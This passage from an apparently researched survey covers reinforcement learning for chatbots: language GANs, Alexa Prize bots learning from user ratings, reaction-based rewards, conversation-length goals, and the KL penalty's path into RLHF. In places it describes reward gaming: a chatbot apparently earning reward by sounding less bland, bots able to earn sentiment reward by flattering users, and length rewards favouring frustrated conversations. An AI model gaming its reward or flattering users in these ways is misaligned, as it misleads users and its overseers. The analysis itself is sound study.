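A real discriminator may not measure resemblance in the intended way, because one reliable difference between human and machine text is enough to separate them, even if that difference is superficial. The checks that Li and colleagues ran on their evaluator suggest that this happened. In two of them, both sets of dialogues came from the same source, so the right accuracy was 50 percent. In the other two, the evaluator had to distinguish real replies from random human utterances, or from the line that came next in the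 conversation. Both of these tasks require judging whether a reply fits the message.

The evaluator's average error over the four checks was 0.193, only moderately better than the 0.25 expected from random guessing, which would have no error on the first two checks and an error of 0.5 on each of the others. If all the evaluator's error came from the last two checks, it was right about 61 percent of the time on them. Yet it identified the ordinary seq2seq model's replies 95 percent of the time, probably from features such as bland wording rather than from how poorly the replies fit the conversation. Since the training discriminator had a similar structure, the chatbot may have earned much of its reward by sounding less bland.

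A classifier based only on which words appeared did worse on the four checks (0.232), and one that combined several kinds of features did better (0.152). The researchers used a classifier that scored between these two because it was a single network that could learn everything from the text. A better discriminator would reduce the problem, but it could also recognise the chatbot's replies more easily, which had made training collapse.

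### Quality and variety together

Supporters of adversarial training had a theoretical reason to expect it to work better than ordinary likelihood training. In likelihood training, a model predicts the next word of text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A GAN avoids it because the generator learns from feedback on text it generated itself.

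In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) tested whether this made GANs better in practice. They point out that many earlier studies had measured only the quality of single sentences, so a model that repeats one good sentence would get a perfect score. GANs are prone to a milder form of this fault, called mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in its training data.

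Lowering any language model's temperature, α, can trade variety for quality. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two words become 0.94 and 0.06. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word.

On an artificial test where lower scores mean better quality, four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, while an ordinary model scored 9.40. But lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50. Lowering it to 0.001 improved the score to 4.58, although the model then produced the same sequence every time. The GANs could therefore have scored better only because their output was less varied.

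To compare models fairly, Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of each and plotted quality against variety. The table shows published results for news text and one setting of the ordinary model. The first measure is the overlap of five-word sequences with real news (higher is better). The second is the overlap among a model's own sentences (lower means more variety).

| Source of the text | Overlap with real news | Overlap with own sentences |
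|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At this temperature, the ordinary model beat LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN had more variety than the ordinary model but much lower quality, so comparing them at a single temperature doesn't show which is better. Over the whole range of temperatures, likelihood training did better than every GAN in the news test. The overlap measure is crude, since two of the models scored higher than real news, but measures based on a separate language model gave the same result.

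Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN with improvements from several papers and tried 300 configurations of it, six times as many as for the ordinary model. The best configurations used a great deal of likelihood training first and then changed the model very slowly, so they stayed close to the ordinary model. Variety dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The researchers conclude that exposure bias was less of a problem than the difficulty of training GANs on text. They report that two independent follow-ups, one of them *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), also found that likelihood training did better than GANs when the temperature was varied.

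These experiments involved free-standing sentences, not replies, so they do not directly contradict the chatbot results. But they suggest a comparison that the 2017 study did not make. Its ordinary seq2seq model had an adversarial success of 4.9 percent when it always picked the most likely word (a temperature of zero) and 37.2 percent at a temperature of 1. At some temperature in between, it should match the adversarial model's 9.8 percent without adversarial training. It is unknown whether people would have liked those replies as much.

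A later paper, *InitialGAN* (2022), claims to present the first language GAN that, without any pretraining, outperforms likelihood training. It changes how the generator represents words so that the discriminator's error can reach it more reliably. If the claim holds, the earlier failures were due more to the training methods of the time than to the adversarial idea. But the paper acknowledges that training is slow, which limits the use of language GANs on large datasets. The generator has to write each text word by word during training, while likelihood training can process all the words in parallel on networks such as Transformers.

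## Learning from chatbot users' ratings and reactions

A public chatbot can get its reward from its users. Amazon let university teams try this in the Alexa Prize, a competition it launched in 2016. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (2018) reports that Amazon chose 15 teams from hundreds of proposals and released their chatbots to millions of Alexa users. Anyone who said "Alexa, let's chat" got one of the bots at random. When the user stopped, Alexa asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that bot again. Users began over a million conversations, according to *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) describes the goal as a bot that could converse coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4.

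### One rating for a whole conversation

Most conversations fell far short of that. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that they averaged about two and a half minutes in 2017. The three researchers worked on Alana, one of the three finalists, and report that users rated fewer than half of the conversations. Some clearly bad conversations got good ratings, and some good ones got bad ratings.

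Ratings of a single bot also varied widely. *Sounding Board* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes the bot that won in 2017. Over one month, its ratings averaged 3.65 with a standard deviation of 1.40. Two in five ratings were 5s, and almost one in four were 1s or 2s. With that much variation, a team comparing two versions of a bot would need about 1,600 ratings of each for a true difference of 0.1 points to be twice its standard error. Only 43 percent of Sounding Board's users gave a rating, so at that rate the team would need about 3,700 conversations per version.

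Much of the variation in ratings had little to do with the choice of replies. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, list other influences, including speech recognition errors, the user's mood, whether the user was a child, and what the user expected the bot to do. For their two best policies, ratings also varied by topic, averaging 3.17 for conversations in which the bot asked about animals, food or films and 2.91 for those in which it asked about news or politics. They also suspect that people who left without rating were often dissatisfied, which would make the available ratings too favourable.

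Users also give the rating only at the end of the conversation. A rating of 2 after 20 replies does not show whether all of them were dull or the last one was a misunderstanding. Shalyminov and colleagues gave every reply the rating of its whole conversation and relied on the volume of data to separate good replies from bad ones.

Users' ratings were hard to predict. Amazon trained a model on 60,000 conversations, and *Conversational AI* (2018) reports a rank correlation of 0.352 between the model's predictions and the actual ratings.

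### How MILABOT chose its replies

Serban and colleagues built MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry. It had 22 components that could each propose a reply. Some filled in templates, some looked up facts, some retrieved comments from Reddit or the *Washington Post*, and some generated sentences with neural networks. When a user said they had two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", a fact about the names for male and female rabbits, and "bye doggie".

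A few questions, such as "What is your name?", had fixed answers. For everything else, a learned policy picked one of the candidate replies. Each action was therefore a whole reply. Training the policy could not cause language drift because it never changed the components that produced the sentences.

The policy used a neural network that scored each candidate reply from 1,458 features of the reply and the conversation. Serban and colleagues first trained it on labels from paid online workers, who gave 199,678 scores from 1 to 5 for how appropriate a reply was. The workers tended to overrate bland replies that suit almost any conversation, so the researchers lowered many of those scores by hand. A policy that always picked the reply with the highest predicted score did much better than chance, but about 46 percent of its choices were still rated 1 or 2.

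Each of these labels applies to a single reply, but a reply that seems fine once may be irritating the fifth time. The researchers therefore tried four ways of taking the rest of the conversation into account, all starting from the network trained on crowd labels.

One method used a learned reward, a linear regression that predicted the user's final rating from 23 features. It was trained on only 3,255 conversations, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with real ratings. Its squared error was 0.96, barely lower than the 0.99 from always guessing the average. The researchers then adjusted the scoring network to match these predictions.

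Another was off-policy REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that learns from recorded conversations. For a reply a after conversation history h, it changes the network's weights in proportion to

[π(a | h) / π_old(a | h)] · ∇ log π(a | h) · r

Here π is the policy under training, and π_old is the policy that chose the reply in the recording. If π is three times as likely as π_old to choose the reply, the example counts three times as much. The reward r is the user's rating divided by the number of turns, or zero if the user's next remark was negative. Most replies in a 20-turn conversation rated 4 therefore earn 0.2. Oddly, the division normally gives a reply in a 40-turn conversation rated 5 a smaller reward (0.125) than a reply in a five-turn conversation rated 2 (0.4). A third method combined REINFORCE with the learned reward.

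The last method was Q-learning in a simplified simulation of dialogue. The simulation reduced the user's latest remark to one of 60 situations, defined by its type (such as a request or a greeting), its sentiment and whether it had any specific content. Each simulated turn had four steps:

1. Draw a recorded conversation at random from those that match the current situation.
2. Let the policy choose a reply to it.
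3. Reward the reply from −2 to 2, using the network trained on crowd labels.
4. Predict the user's next situation and return to step 1.

The simulation took each next turn from an existing conversation instead of writing a user's reply, so that turn could come from a conversation about a different topic. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), which presents a more general form of the method, warns that the policy may overfit the simulator. The policy also gave little weight to later rewards, since the highest discount factor the researchers tried was 0.5, which reduces a reward three turns away to an eighth of its value.

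### The live tests

In the summer of 2017, MILABOT assigned Alexa users to these policies at random. The baseline was a rule that used a question-answering service's answer if it returned one, and a template reply otherwise. The table gives averages with 95 percent confidence intervals. Length counts both speakers' utterances.

| Test and policy | Rating | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Test 1, about 200 users per policy** | | |
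| Simple rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 | 31.8 ± 6.0 |
| Crowd labels | 2.80 ± 0.21 | 34.9 ± 8.1 |
| Crowd labels, learned reward | 2.74 ± 0.21 | 27.8 ± 5.1 |
| REINFORCE | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 37.5 ± 7.2 |
| REINFORCE, learned reward | 2.84 ± 0.23 | 34.6 ± 11.6 |
| Q-learning in simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 30.3 ± 4.6 |
| **Test 2, about 600 users per policy** | | |
| REINFORCE | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 34.5 ± 3.8 |
| Q-learning in simulation | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 31.8 ± 3.7 |
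| **Test 3, about 300 users per policy** | | |
| REINFORCE | 3.03 ± 0.18 | 30.9 ± 5.0 |
| Q-learning in simulation | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 33.7 ± 5.8 |

(The full report gives two conflicting sample sizes for test 2. The figure here comes from Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, and fits the width of the intervals.)

Only Q-learning's lead in the first test was statistically significant, and only barely. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the other direction. On a two-tailed test, Q-learning's lead over the simple rule narrowly misses significance (p ≈ 0.06), even before correcting for the five comparisons.

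Q-learning's lead also did not reappear in later tests. REINFORCE scored higher in test 2 and the two were level in test 3, but neither difference was significant. The average difference across the three tests, weighted by precision, is less than 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Serban and colleagues suggest that Q-learning's riskier, more specific replies suited the children who used the system during the summer holidays. But Q-learning caught up with REINFORCE in test 3, after the holidays had ended, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

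Serban and colleagues' conclusion that both policies substantially improved on all the others is too strong. The other policies were included only in test 1, where REINFORCE and the simple rule had the same average score. REINFORCE scored higher in the later tests, but by then the bot had changed slightly and so had its users, and they warn against comparing scores from different tests. The differences in conversation length between the two leading policies were within the margin of error in every test.

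### Sounding Board's designed control

MILABOT did not reach the final. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that three judges evaluated the finalists: Alana, Alquist and Sounding Board. The University of Washington's Sounding Board won with an average score of 3.17 and an average conversation length of 10 minutes 22 seconds.

Its dialogue manager descended from the hand-built systems of the 1990s. A master program managed the overall conversation, and smaller programs called miniskills handled particular kinds of exchange, such as sharing a fact, discussing a film or asking personality questions. At each turn, the manager first checked whether the user wanted a new topic. If not, it followed rules that depended on the current state and checked which miniskills could meet the user's request. It then produced a list of dialogue acts for the language generator.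 It also told users what they could do, for example by offering robots, Batman or Superman as topics and explaining that they could say "next" to change the subject.

Fang and colleagues do not mention reinforcement learning in their account of this manager. Text classifiers helped interpret what users said, but people designed how the system controlled the conversation. The designers also put much of their effort into the material, a collection of facts, news and film data that the system updated daily and filtered for offensive content.

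Sounding Board's victory shows that a team could win in 2017 without learning a policy from ratings. It does not show that designed control beats a learned policy, because Sounding Board and MILABOT differed in content as well as control. Their scores are also not directly comparable, since judges gave Sounding Board its 3.17 and Alexa users gave MILABOT's best policy its 3.15.

### Learning from how users react

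Most users never give a rating, but their replies to the bot contain clues about how the conversation is going. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used such clues as rewards in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They put over 40 neural chatbots on a website, recorded 14,232 pairs of user input and bot response, and trained new policies on these logs. Learning from logs, or offline learning, spares users the early stages of training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a policy mostly produces nonsense in those stages. Offline learning also lets researchers check the policy before anyone talks to it.

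The total reward combined seven measures with roughly equal weights. Five came from the user's side of the conversation:

- how positive the user's words were
- whether the mood improved during the conversation
- how many words the user typed
- how often "ha" appeared in the user's reply
- how long the conversation lasted

The other two rewarded the bot for staying close in meaning to the user's message and for asking questions.

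The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, a problem that probably affected NJFun too, and offline learning makes it worse. Here the policy chooses each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the logs cover few of the possible choices. Even if every word had a true Q-value of 0, random errors with a standard deviation of 1 would put the highest estimate at about 4. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would discover the mistake by trying that word, but an offline system can't try it during training.

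Jaques and colleagues kept the policy close to a pretrained language model by adding a KL penalty, as RLHF later did. For each word, the policy receives

r − β · log(π / π₀)

where r is the reward, π is the probability the policy gives the word, and π₀ is the probability the pretrained model gives it. (They divide the reward by 2 instead of multiplying the penalty, which is equivalent to β = 2.) If a word earns a reward of 1 and the policy has doubled its probability from 0.1 to 0.2, the net reward is 1 − 2 × 0.69 = −0.39.

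For a single choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies each word's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 2, a reward of 2 multiplies a word's probability by about 2.7 relative to that of a word with no reward. A word with a one-in-a-million probability under the pretrained model therefore remains very unlikely. The penalty thus discourages both ungrammatical text and words whose Q-values are guesses.

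Ninety paid online workers chatted with the resulting bots and rated their overall quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. In the table, "cautious estimates" means the algorithm computes several noisy estimates of each future Q-value and uses the lowest. "Soft" Q-learning replaces the maximum over next words with a smoother function that is less sensitive to a single overestimate.

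| Method | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Total (5 to 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 10.9 |
| Q-learning, cautious estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 11.1 |
| Q-learning, KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 14.0 |
| Soft Q-learning, KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.7 |

(The published total for the first row is 11.91, but its five ratings add up to 10.92.)

The policies with the penalty did significantly better. Without it, Q-learning asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum of 30 words, with results such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the bots wrote more plausible English and became noticeably more polite and cheerful.

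In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that their trained bots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the pretrained model did, but did not get better quality ratings. The penalty did prevent reinforcement learning from ruining the chatbot. The bot that drew the most reward in its ten best conversations was also not the one with the highest ratings.

They then trained a separate bot on each reward, keeping the penalty in every case. The bot rewarded for positive sentiment had the highest total (15.4), and the one rewarded for asking questions came second (14.7), although the question bonus had produced endless repetition in the experiment by Saleh and colleagues. A bot trained on users' up and down votes scored 13.0. Jaques and colleagues conclude that implicit reactions are a more practical source of reward than votes, since few people voted. The totals have margins of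 error of about 1.5 points, so most of the ranking is uncertain. Sentiment is also a flawed reward, because a bot can earn it by flattering people, and polite users may respond warmly to a poor reply.

### Conversation length as a goal

The bot that Jaques and colleagues trained to prolong conversations scored 13.6, in the middle of the group. Others had made length their main goal, as Microsoft did with XiaoIce, a social chatbot it released in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and Gao (2018) treat chatting as an MDP and optimise the expected number of turns per session. They report an average of 23, which they say is higher than for other chatbots and for conversations between people. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) gives the longest session as 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, and takes such figures as proof of the bot's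 value to its users.

Rewarding a chatbot for turns per session reverses the turn penalty of task systems. If a bot misunderstands a question and the user needs two more turns to correct it, those turns lower the standard reward for a booking system by two points but raise the chatbot's reward by two.

People tend to leave a boring chatbot, so the length of a conversation is some evidence of enjoyment. An Amazon analysis cited in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) found that longer conversations went with higher ratings across all the Alexa Prize bots. The link was weak within individual bots, with a correlation of 0.14 for Sounding Board and 0.11 for Alana. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* found a different pattern for its own bot, and suggests that users became dissatisfied when it ran out of new material. A better bot may therefore keep people talking longer, but making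 a given bot's conversations longer won't necessarily make people like it more.

In MILABOT's results, too, longer conversations did not reliably get higher ratings. The policy with the highest rating in test 1 had the second-shortest conversations. Across the six policies, conversations of fewer than 10 utterances and those of 40 or more both averaged about 3.1, while those of 10 to 19 averaged 2.6. MILABOT's conversations were also longer than the finalists', which averaged 26 utterances, but the finalists had a higher average rating, 3.31. Serban and colleagues suspect that some of REINFORCE's long conversations came from frustrated users repeating themselves in the hope of a better answer.

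Shalyminov and colleagues make the best case for using conversation length as a training signal. They trained one network to pick replies from long conversations and another to pick replies from highly rated ones. They then tested whether each network could tell a reply that a user had praised ("that's pretty cool") from a random one. With equal amounts of data, the network trained on ratings was right 84.7 percent of the time and the one trained on length 82.4 percent. But every conversation has a length, so the network trained on length could use far more data, and with more examples it reached 87 percent. A hand-written formula that included the three rewards of Li and colleagues scored 47.8 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

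However, a random reply is easy to reject, and nobody in this experiment talked to a bot controlled by the length-trained network. The researchers had also removed the longest conversations from the training data, partly because users repeated themselves over and over in some of them. In Alana's logs, length correlated with the number of both positive remarks (0.67) and negative ones (0.49). A policy that learns from length alone can't distinguish good long conversations from bad ones, and it can produce more of the bad ones when it talks to users.

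Other measures may be harder to inflate. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that information systems use the number of turns as a sign of short-term engagement and the number of sessions per user as a sign of long-term engagement. A confused user may stay for ten more turns but is less likely to come back the next day. Fang and colleagues compared Sounding Board conversations of similar length (36 to 50 turns). Users seemed engaged in 62.5 percent of the topics in conversations they rated 5, compared with 28.6 percent in those they rated 1 or 2. The system itself estimated engagement, so a policy trained on this measure might learn to exploit errors in its estimates.

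## Why learned policies rarely reached products

In 2006, nine years after the first experiments, Paek, a researcher at Microsoft, asked whether reinforcement learning was ready for commercial dialogue systems and answered "Probably not". Williams was more hopeful in 2010 and thought industry might adopt POMDP systems in the near future. In 2013, Young and colleagues, including Williams, still thought commercial deployment was probably some way off. *From research to industry*, an article from around 2016 by researchers at the French telephone company Orange, calls commercial successes very rare and names only one, a telephone service that arranged repair appointments.

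POMDP systems answered real bus enquiries in Pittsburgh, and learned policies later chose replies for Alexa users, but both were research projects. Nobody seems to have counted commercial deployments, and a company could have used a learned policy without publishing anything. The claim that such deployments were rare therefore relies on accounts from people who worked in the field.

### What developers objected to

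Companies that build telephone systems have clients to answer to, and they want to know in advance what a system will say. The industry called this requirement VUI-completeness, after "voice user interface". The design has to specify the system's behaviour in every situation that can arise, including unexpected remarks from callers. *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier, 2010) gives the example of a single question, whether the caller accepts a proposed appointment. The designer specifies the wording, including the parts a program fills in, and what happens if the caller says yes, says no, asks for a repetition, stays silent or says something the system can't interpret. Williams estimates that a large commercial design contains about 100 pages of such flowcharts.

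A flowchart also makes it easy to repair a single fault. Paek imagines a client who tries the system and is puzzled by something it did after several exchanges. With a flowchart, the developer can find the relevant condition and change it, whereas a learned policy's action may depend on the reward, the states, the transition probabilities and the discount factor together.

In the booking example, suppose a client complains about one unnecessary confirmation and the developer raises the penalty for confirming from 1 to 3. The threshold for acting without confirmation then falls from 0.94 to 0.82 in every call, and the system issues more wrong tickets. The developer could instead override that one action by hand. The policy would no longer be optimal for its data, but Paek thinks this may not matter to a developer who only wanted a reasonable first draft.

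Paek compares dialogue management with speech recognition to show how strongly developers might resist learned policies. Statistical language models, which estimate how likely a sequence of words is, had been around longer than hand-written grammars. Yet most commercial developers still preferred grammars because the effect of a change was predictable. This is only an analogy, and Paek stresses that his conclusions are opinions. But Putois and colleagues report the same attitude in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (2008). Citing Paek and Pieraccini, they say that developers rejected fully automated design because they saw it as an uncontrollable black box.

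The reward was another problem. Paek calls it perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method, because researchers almost always set it by intuition, even though small changes to it could greatly change the policy. He thought developers who wanted a particular behaviour might do better to write a rule they understood. A fixed reward may also suit only some callers. A penalty for each turn makes sense for someone who wants to buy a ticket, but not for someone who wants to compare the prices of several holidays.

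Four years later, Williams reported that practitioners still tried different reward values until the policy looked reasonable. Developers who work this way judge the system by its behaviour, as they would with a flowchart, but can change that behaviour only indirectly, through the reward.

Moving to a new service meant doing much of the work again. Researchers had not agreed on a set of state variables that would suit every domain, and Paek points out that adding even one variable after launch means relearning the entire policy. A designer working with a flowchart only has to add a branch. Training on a simulated user also required building the simulator, and Gašić and colleagues acknowledged that this extra work cancelled out many of the claimed benefits of statistical systems.

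People in or close to the industry have made all of these objections on record. Another plausible reason is that companies did not want a system to experiment on paying customers, though there is less evidence for this. Paek says that exploring many actions with real users is impractical and burdensome, but he is explaining why researchers used simulators. None of these accounts describes a company that rejected reinforcement learning to protect its callers.

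### Rules that nominate, learning that chooses

In 2008, Williams proposed a compromise in which a hand-written manager lists the permitted actions at each turn and a POMDP policy picks one. NJFun's builders had also restricted the system's choices, but they fixed the permitted actions for each state in advance. In Williams's design, the manager has its own memory and draws up the list during the call, so it can enforce rules about anything that happened earlier in the call.

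The policy decides using a short list of features, which can come from the belief state or from the hand-written manager. This is useful because a dialogue system is unsure about some things and certain about others. For the voice dialler, the features might look like this after a caller has asked for Jason Williams:

| Feature | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely listing | Belief state | 0.62 |
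| Probability of the most likely type of phone | Belief state | 0.90 |
| Types of phone available for that listing | Hand-written manager | Two |
| Several people with that name | Hand-written manager | No |
| Confirmation already requested | Hand-written manager | No |

Suppose the rules nominate three actions: asking for the name again, confirming "Jason Williams", and connecting the call. Take the booking rewards, with 7 as the value of asking again, and ignore the choice of phone. Connecting is worth 20 × 0.62 − 10 = 2.4 and confirming is worth 6 + 3 × 0.62 = 7.9, so the policy confirms. If the caller says "yes", the last feature changes, and a rule against confirming twice can remove confirming from the next list of actions, so the policy can never break that rule.

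The dialler took calls every day at AT&T Labs, where Williams worked. *System and method for generating manually designed and automatically optimized spoken dialog*, a patent dating back to a July 2009 filing, also combines manual design with automatic learning. Neither is evidence that a client bought such a system.

Putois and colleagues call Williams's design a great step towards industry but give two reasons why it still fell short. Companies can't expect their developers to know how to model and tune a POMDP. Developers also control the list of actions but can't see why the policy prefers one of them, so they can't apply what it has learned to another service.

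Williams, Asadi and Zweig applied the idea to neural networks in *Hybrid Code Networks* (2017). Their recurrent network, which passes a summary of the conversation from each turn to the next, gives every possible action a probability, and the developer's code can set the probability of forbidden actions to zero. The network outperformed two customer-support systems already in commercial use, but the version in that comparison had learned by imitating example dialogues. The researchers tested reinforcement learning separately, with a simulated user, so the comparison does not show whether reinforcement learning would have improved either product.

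### The French repair line

The success story in Orange's article is 1013+, a telephone service for landline faults in France. Orange, then called France Télécom, added learning to it in October 2009. Putois and colleagues describe it as the first commercial spoken dialogue system to learn online, meaning from its live calls.

The service first asks callers why they are calling. If a caller's line is out of order, the service runs automatic tests. If these confirm the fault, it tries to schedule a technician's visit. If it can't find a time that suits the caller, it transfers the call to a person.

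Putois and colleagues say in one place that 1013+ receives millions of calls a year and schedules about 8,000 appointments a week, but in another that it receives about 8,000 calls a month. The monthly figure may cover only the calls that reached the part of the system that learned.

Designers wrote all the options, and the algorithm chose among them:

- whether to offer a time or ask the caller to suggest one
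- whether the system spoke as "I", as "we" or impersonally
- which wording or intonation to use for certain sentences

The method built on *Hybridisation of Expertise and Reinforcement Learning in Dialogue Systems* (Laroche, Putois and colleagues, 2009), which aimed to add learning to hand-built industrial systems. The method creates each state automatically when a call first reaches it, and it has no parameters to tune. The developer has to decide which variables each choice should depend on, and has to write a reward. Here the reward was 30 points for an appointment, 10 for a transfer to a person and nothing if the caller hung up, minus one point each time the system failed to hear or understand the caller.

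This reward avoided a problem in the live training in Cambridge, where callers often reported success after the system had failed. Callers to 1013+ had to explicitly accept a time to complete the booking, so the system could record whether it had succeeded without asking for their opinion.

| Outcome | Random choice among options | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment made | 51% | 70% |
| Transferred to a person | about 36% | about 20% |
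| Neither (by subtraction) | about 13% | about 10% |

The policy learned to offer callers a time and to use impersonal wording. When the system asked callers to suggest a time, they often hesitated or talked to somebody else in the room, which made speech recognition less accurate.

Appointments rose by 19 percentage points while transfers fell by about 16, so most of the gain probably came from calls that a person would otherwise have handled. This saves the company money, but it makes less difference to callers than one would expect from the completion rate.

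The baseline was again a random policy. Putois and colleagues do not report how the previous version of the service had performed, or what the designers would have chosen. If a designer already suspected that callers would rather be offered a time than suggest one, they could have achieved part of the gain without any learning.

Each of the company's servers learned separately. The average score rose for 20 days, then dropped noticeably when the company added new servers, which had to start from scratch. In the second month, the new servers arrived at the same policy as the old ones, which is good evidence that the learned preferences were not due to chance.

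The drop also shows how much exploration can reduce success. Over 8,000 calls, choosing at random instead of using the learned policy would mean about 1,500 fewer automatic appointments. But a designer had written all the options for real callers, and many of the callers who missed out would still have reached a person, whereas callers to the untrained Cambridge system had neither protection.

Putois and colleagues also made the results readable by displaying statistics from real calls on the flowchart in their design tool, separately for each option. For one wording of the offer, 11.78 percent of callers gave no answer in time. Of the answers that the system recognised, 80 percent accepted the appointment, 13.33 percent refused it and 6.67 percent were ones the system could not interpret. (These last three figures are exact fifteenths, so the sample may have been very small.) Developers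 used such figures to remove weak options and write new ones. They could also apply a finding such as "offer a time first" to another service as an ordinary design rule.

The tool also saved development time. The team built the five main alternatives in less than a month, whereas a single one had taken a month and a half in earlier versions.

### One-step choices in later assistants

Commercial assistants later learned from users on a much larger scale, but not necessarily by learning a dialogue policy. People who get the wrong song from Amazon's Alexa often rephrase the request. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that collects these rephrasings from millions of customers and uses them to rewrite requests that are likely to fail. In tests on live traffic, it cut the failure rate of rewritten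 requests by more than 30 percent.

Their system uses a Markov chain to estimate which rephrasing usually succeeds. It makes one decision, before the assistant acts on the request, and does not plan what to ask or confirm in later turns. It shows that learning from users' behaviour could work in a product, but it is not a learned dialogue policy.

### Was the learning at fault, or the business?

Paek thought commercial resistance was a bigger obstacle than the method's technical problems. Even if researchers solved most of those problems, he expected developers to give up control only after seeing learned policies beat their own designs in every domain, and their clients would need convincing too.

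Orange's later experience supports him. Layla El Asri, a doctoral student at the company, developed methods to learn the variables and the reward from dialogues that users or experts had rated. 1013+ had left both to developers. She tested her methods on 1,734 dialogues with an appointment system, and they reduced the state to fewer than 20 typical situations, which a designer could read through. Orange reports that developers still favoured simple systems over ones with reinforcement learning, even though learning had been shown to halve the number of failed dialogues. Developers cared more about robustness, readability and easy maintenance.

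This is a research laboratory's view of its colleagues, but according to the same article, the algorithms were also computationally heavy, and nobody had yet worked out how to run them without risking interruptions to the service. Williams says that automating even a few percent more calls would have had real commercial impact, so companies did have a reason to be interested.

The case for learned policies was also weaker than their supporters suggested. Neither NJFun's experiment nor the PyDial benchmark showed that learned policies reliably beat good hand-written ones, so developers lacked strong evidence for replacing their flowcharts.

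The French service, 1013+, shows that designers' loss of control could be solved. Once designers had written every option and could read the results, a large company let an algorithm choose among the options during real calls. But 1013+ also had a research laboratory behind it, plenty of callers and a clear signal of success built into the task. Most services lacked at least one of these, and for them a shortage of data and trustworthy rewards limited what the learning methods could do, whatever their developers thought about control.

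## Which lessons carried over to RLHF for conversational language models

Researchers who train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have run into several failures that dialogue researchers met first. They may have learned from the earlier work or solved the same problems independently. The best evidence that a lesson carried over is a citation or an author's own statement. Some of these judgements are tentative, because authors can cite work that didn't influence them and can know work they don't cite.

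### The KL penalty, from melodies to InstructGPT

The KL penalty has the best-documented history, and it began outside dialogue research. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to write melodies and design molecules. For the melodies, they trained a network on real examples and kept a frozen copy of it. They then rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory and penalised it for moving away from the frozen copy's probabilities. The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory.

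Part of the problem came from dialogue research. Li and colleagues had trained a chatbot on hand-written rewards in 2016, and Jaques and her co-authors objected that reinforcement learning had overwritten what the network learned from data, which is dangerous when the reward is incomplete.

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues used the same objective for the chatbots they trained on users' reactions. Later that year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a large language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They write that they use a KL constraint "Following Jaques et al. (2017; 2019)", citing the chatbot paper and the published version of the music paper.

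The next step was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say that their method follows work by Ziegler's team and a later OpenAI paper on summaries. They add that this line of work was "in turn influenced by" experiments in dialogue and other fields, and they list the 2019 chatbot paper first. However, the sentence that introduces their KL penalty has no citation.

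| Work | What the model writes | Reference model | Stated purpose of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequence Tutor* | Melodies and molecules | Network trained on data | Keep what the data taught when the reward is imperfect |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Chatbot replies | Pretrained chatbot | Avoid overestimated Q-values for untried words |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Story continuations and summaries | Pretrained language model | Keep variety, keep text coherent, and stay where the reward model is valid |
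| Ouyang and colleagues | Replies to instructions | GPT-3 after imitating human demonstrations | Limit over-optimisation of the reward model |

Dialogue research was therefore a documented intermediate step toward RLHF. Ziegler's team cited both papers, but the music paper already had the formula, so the team might have arrived at the same method without the chatbot research. The chatbot research added evidence that the penalty helped when the reward came from people. The penalty is still in use, and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 among its training settings.

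A second remedy probably wasn't inherited from dialogue research, despite resembling earlier work. Lewis and colleagues had mixed ordinary training on human dialogues into reinforcement learning to keep their negotiation agents' English intact. Ouyang's team similarly mixed in next-word prediction on GPT-3's original training text, but they did so because scores on public tests, such as reading comprehension, had fallen during RLHF. They don't mention the negotiation agents in their review of earlier work.

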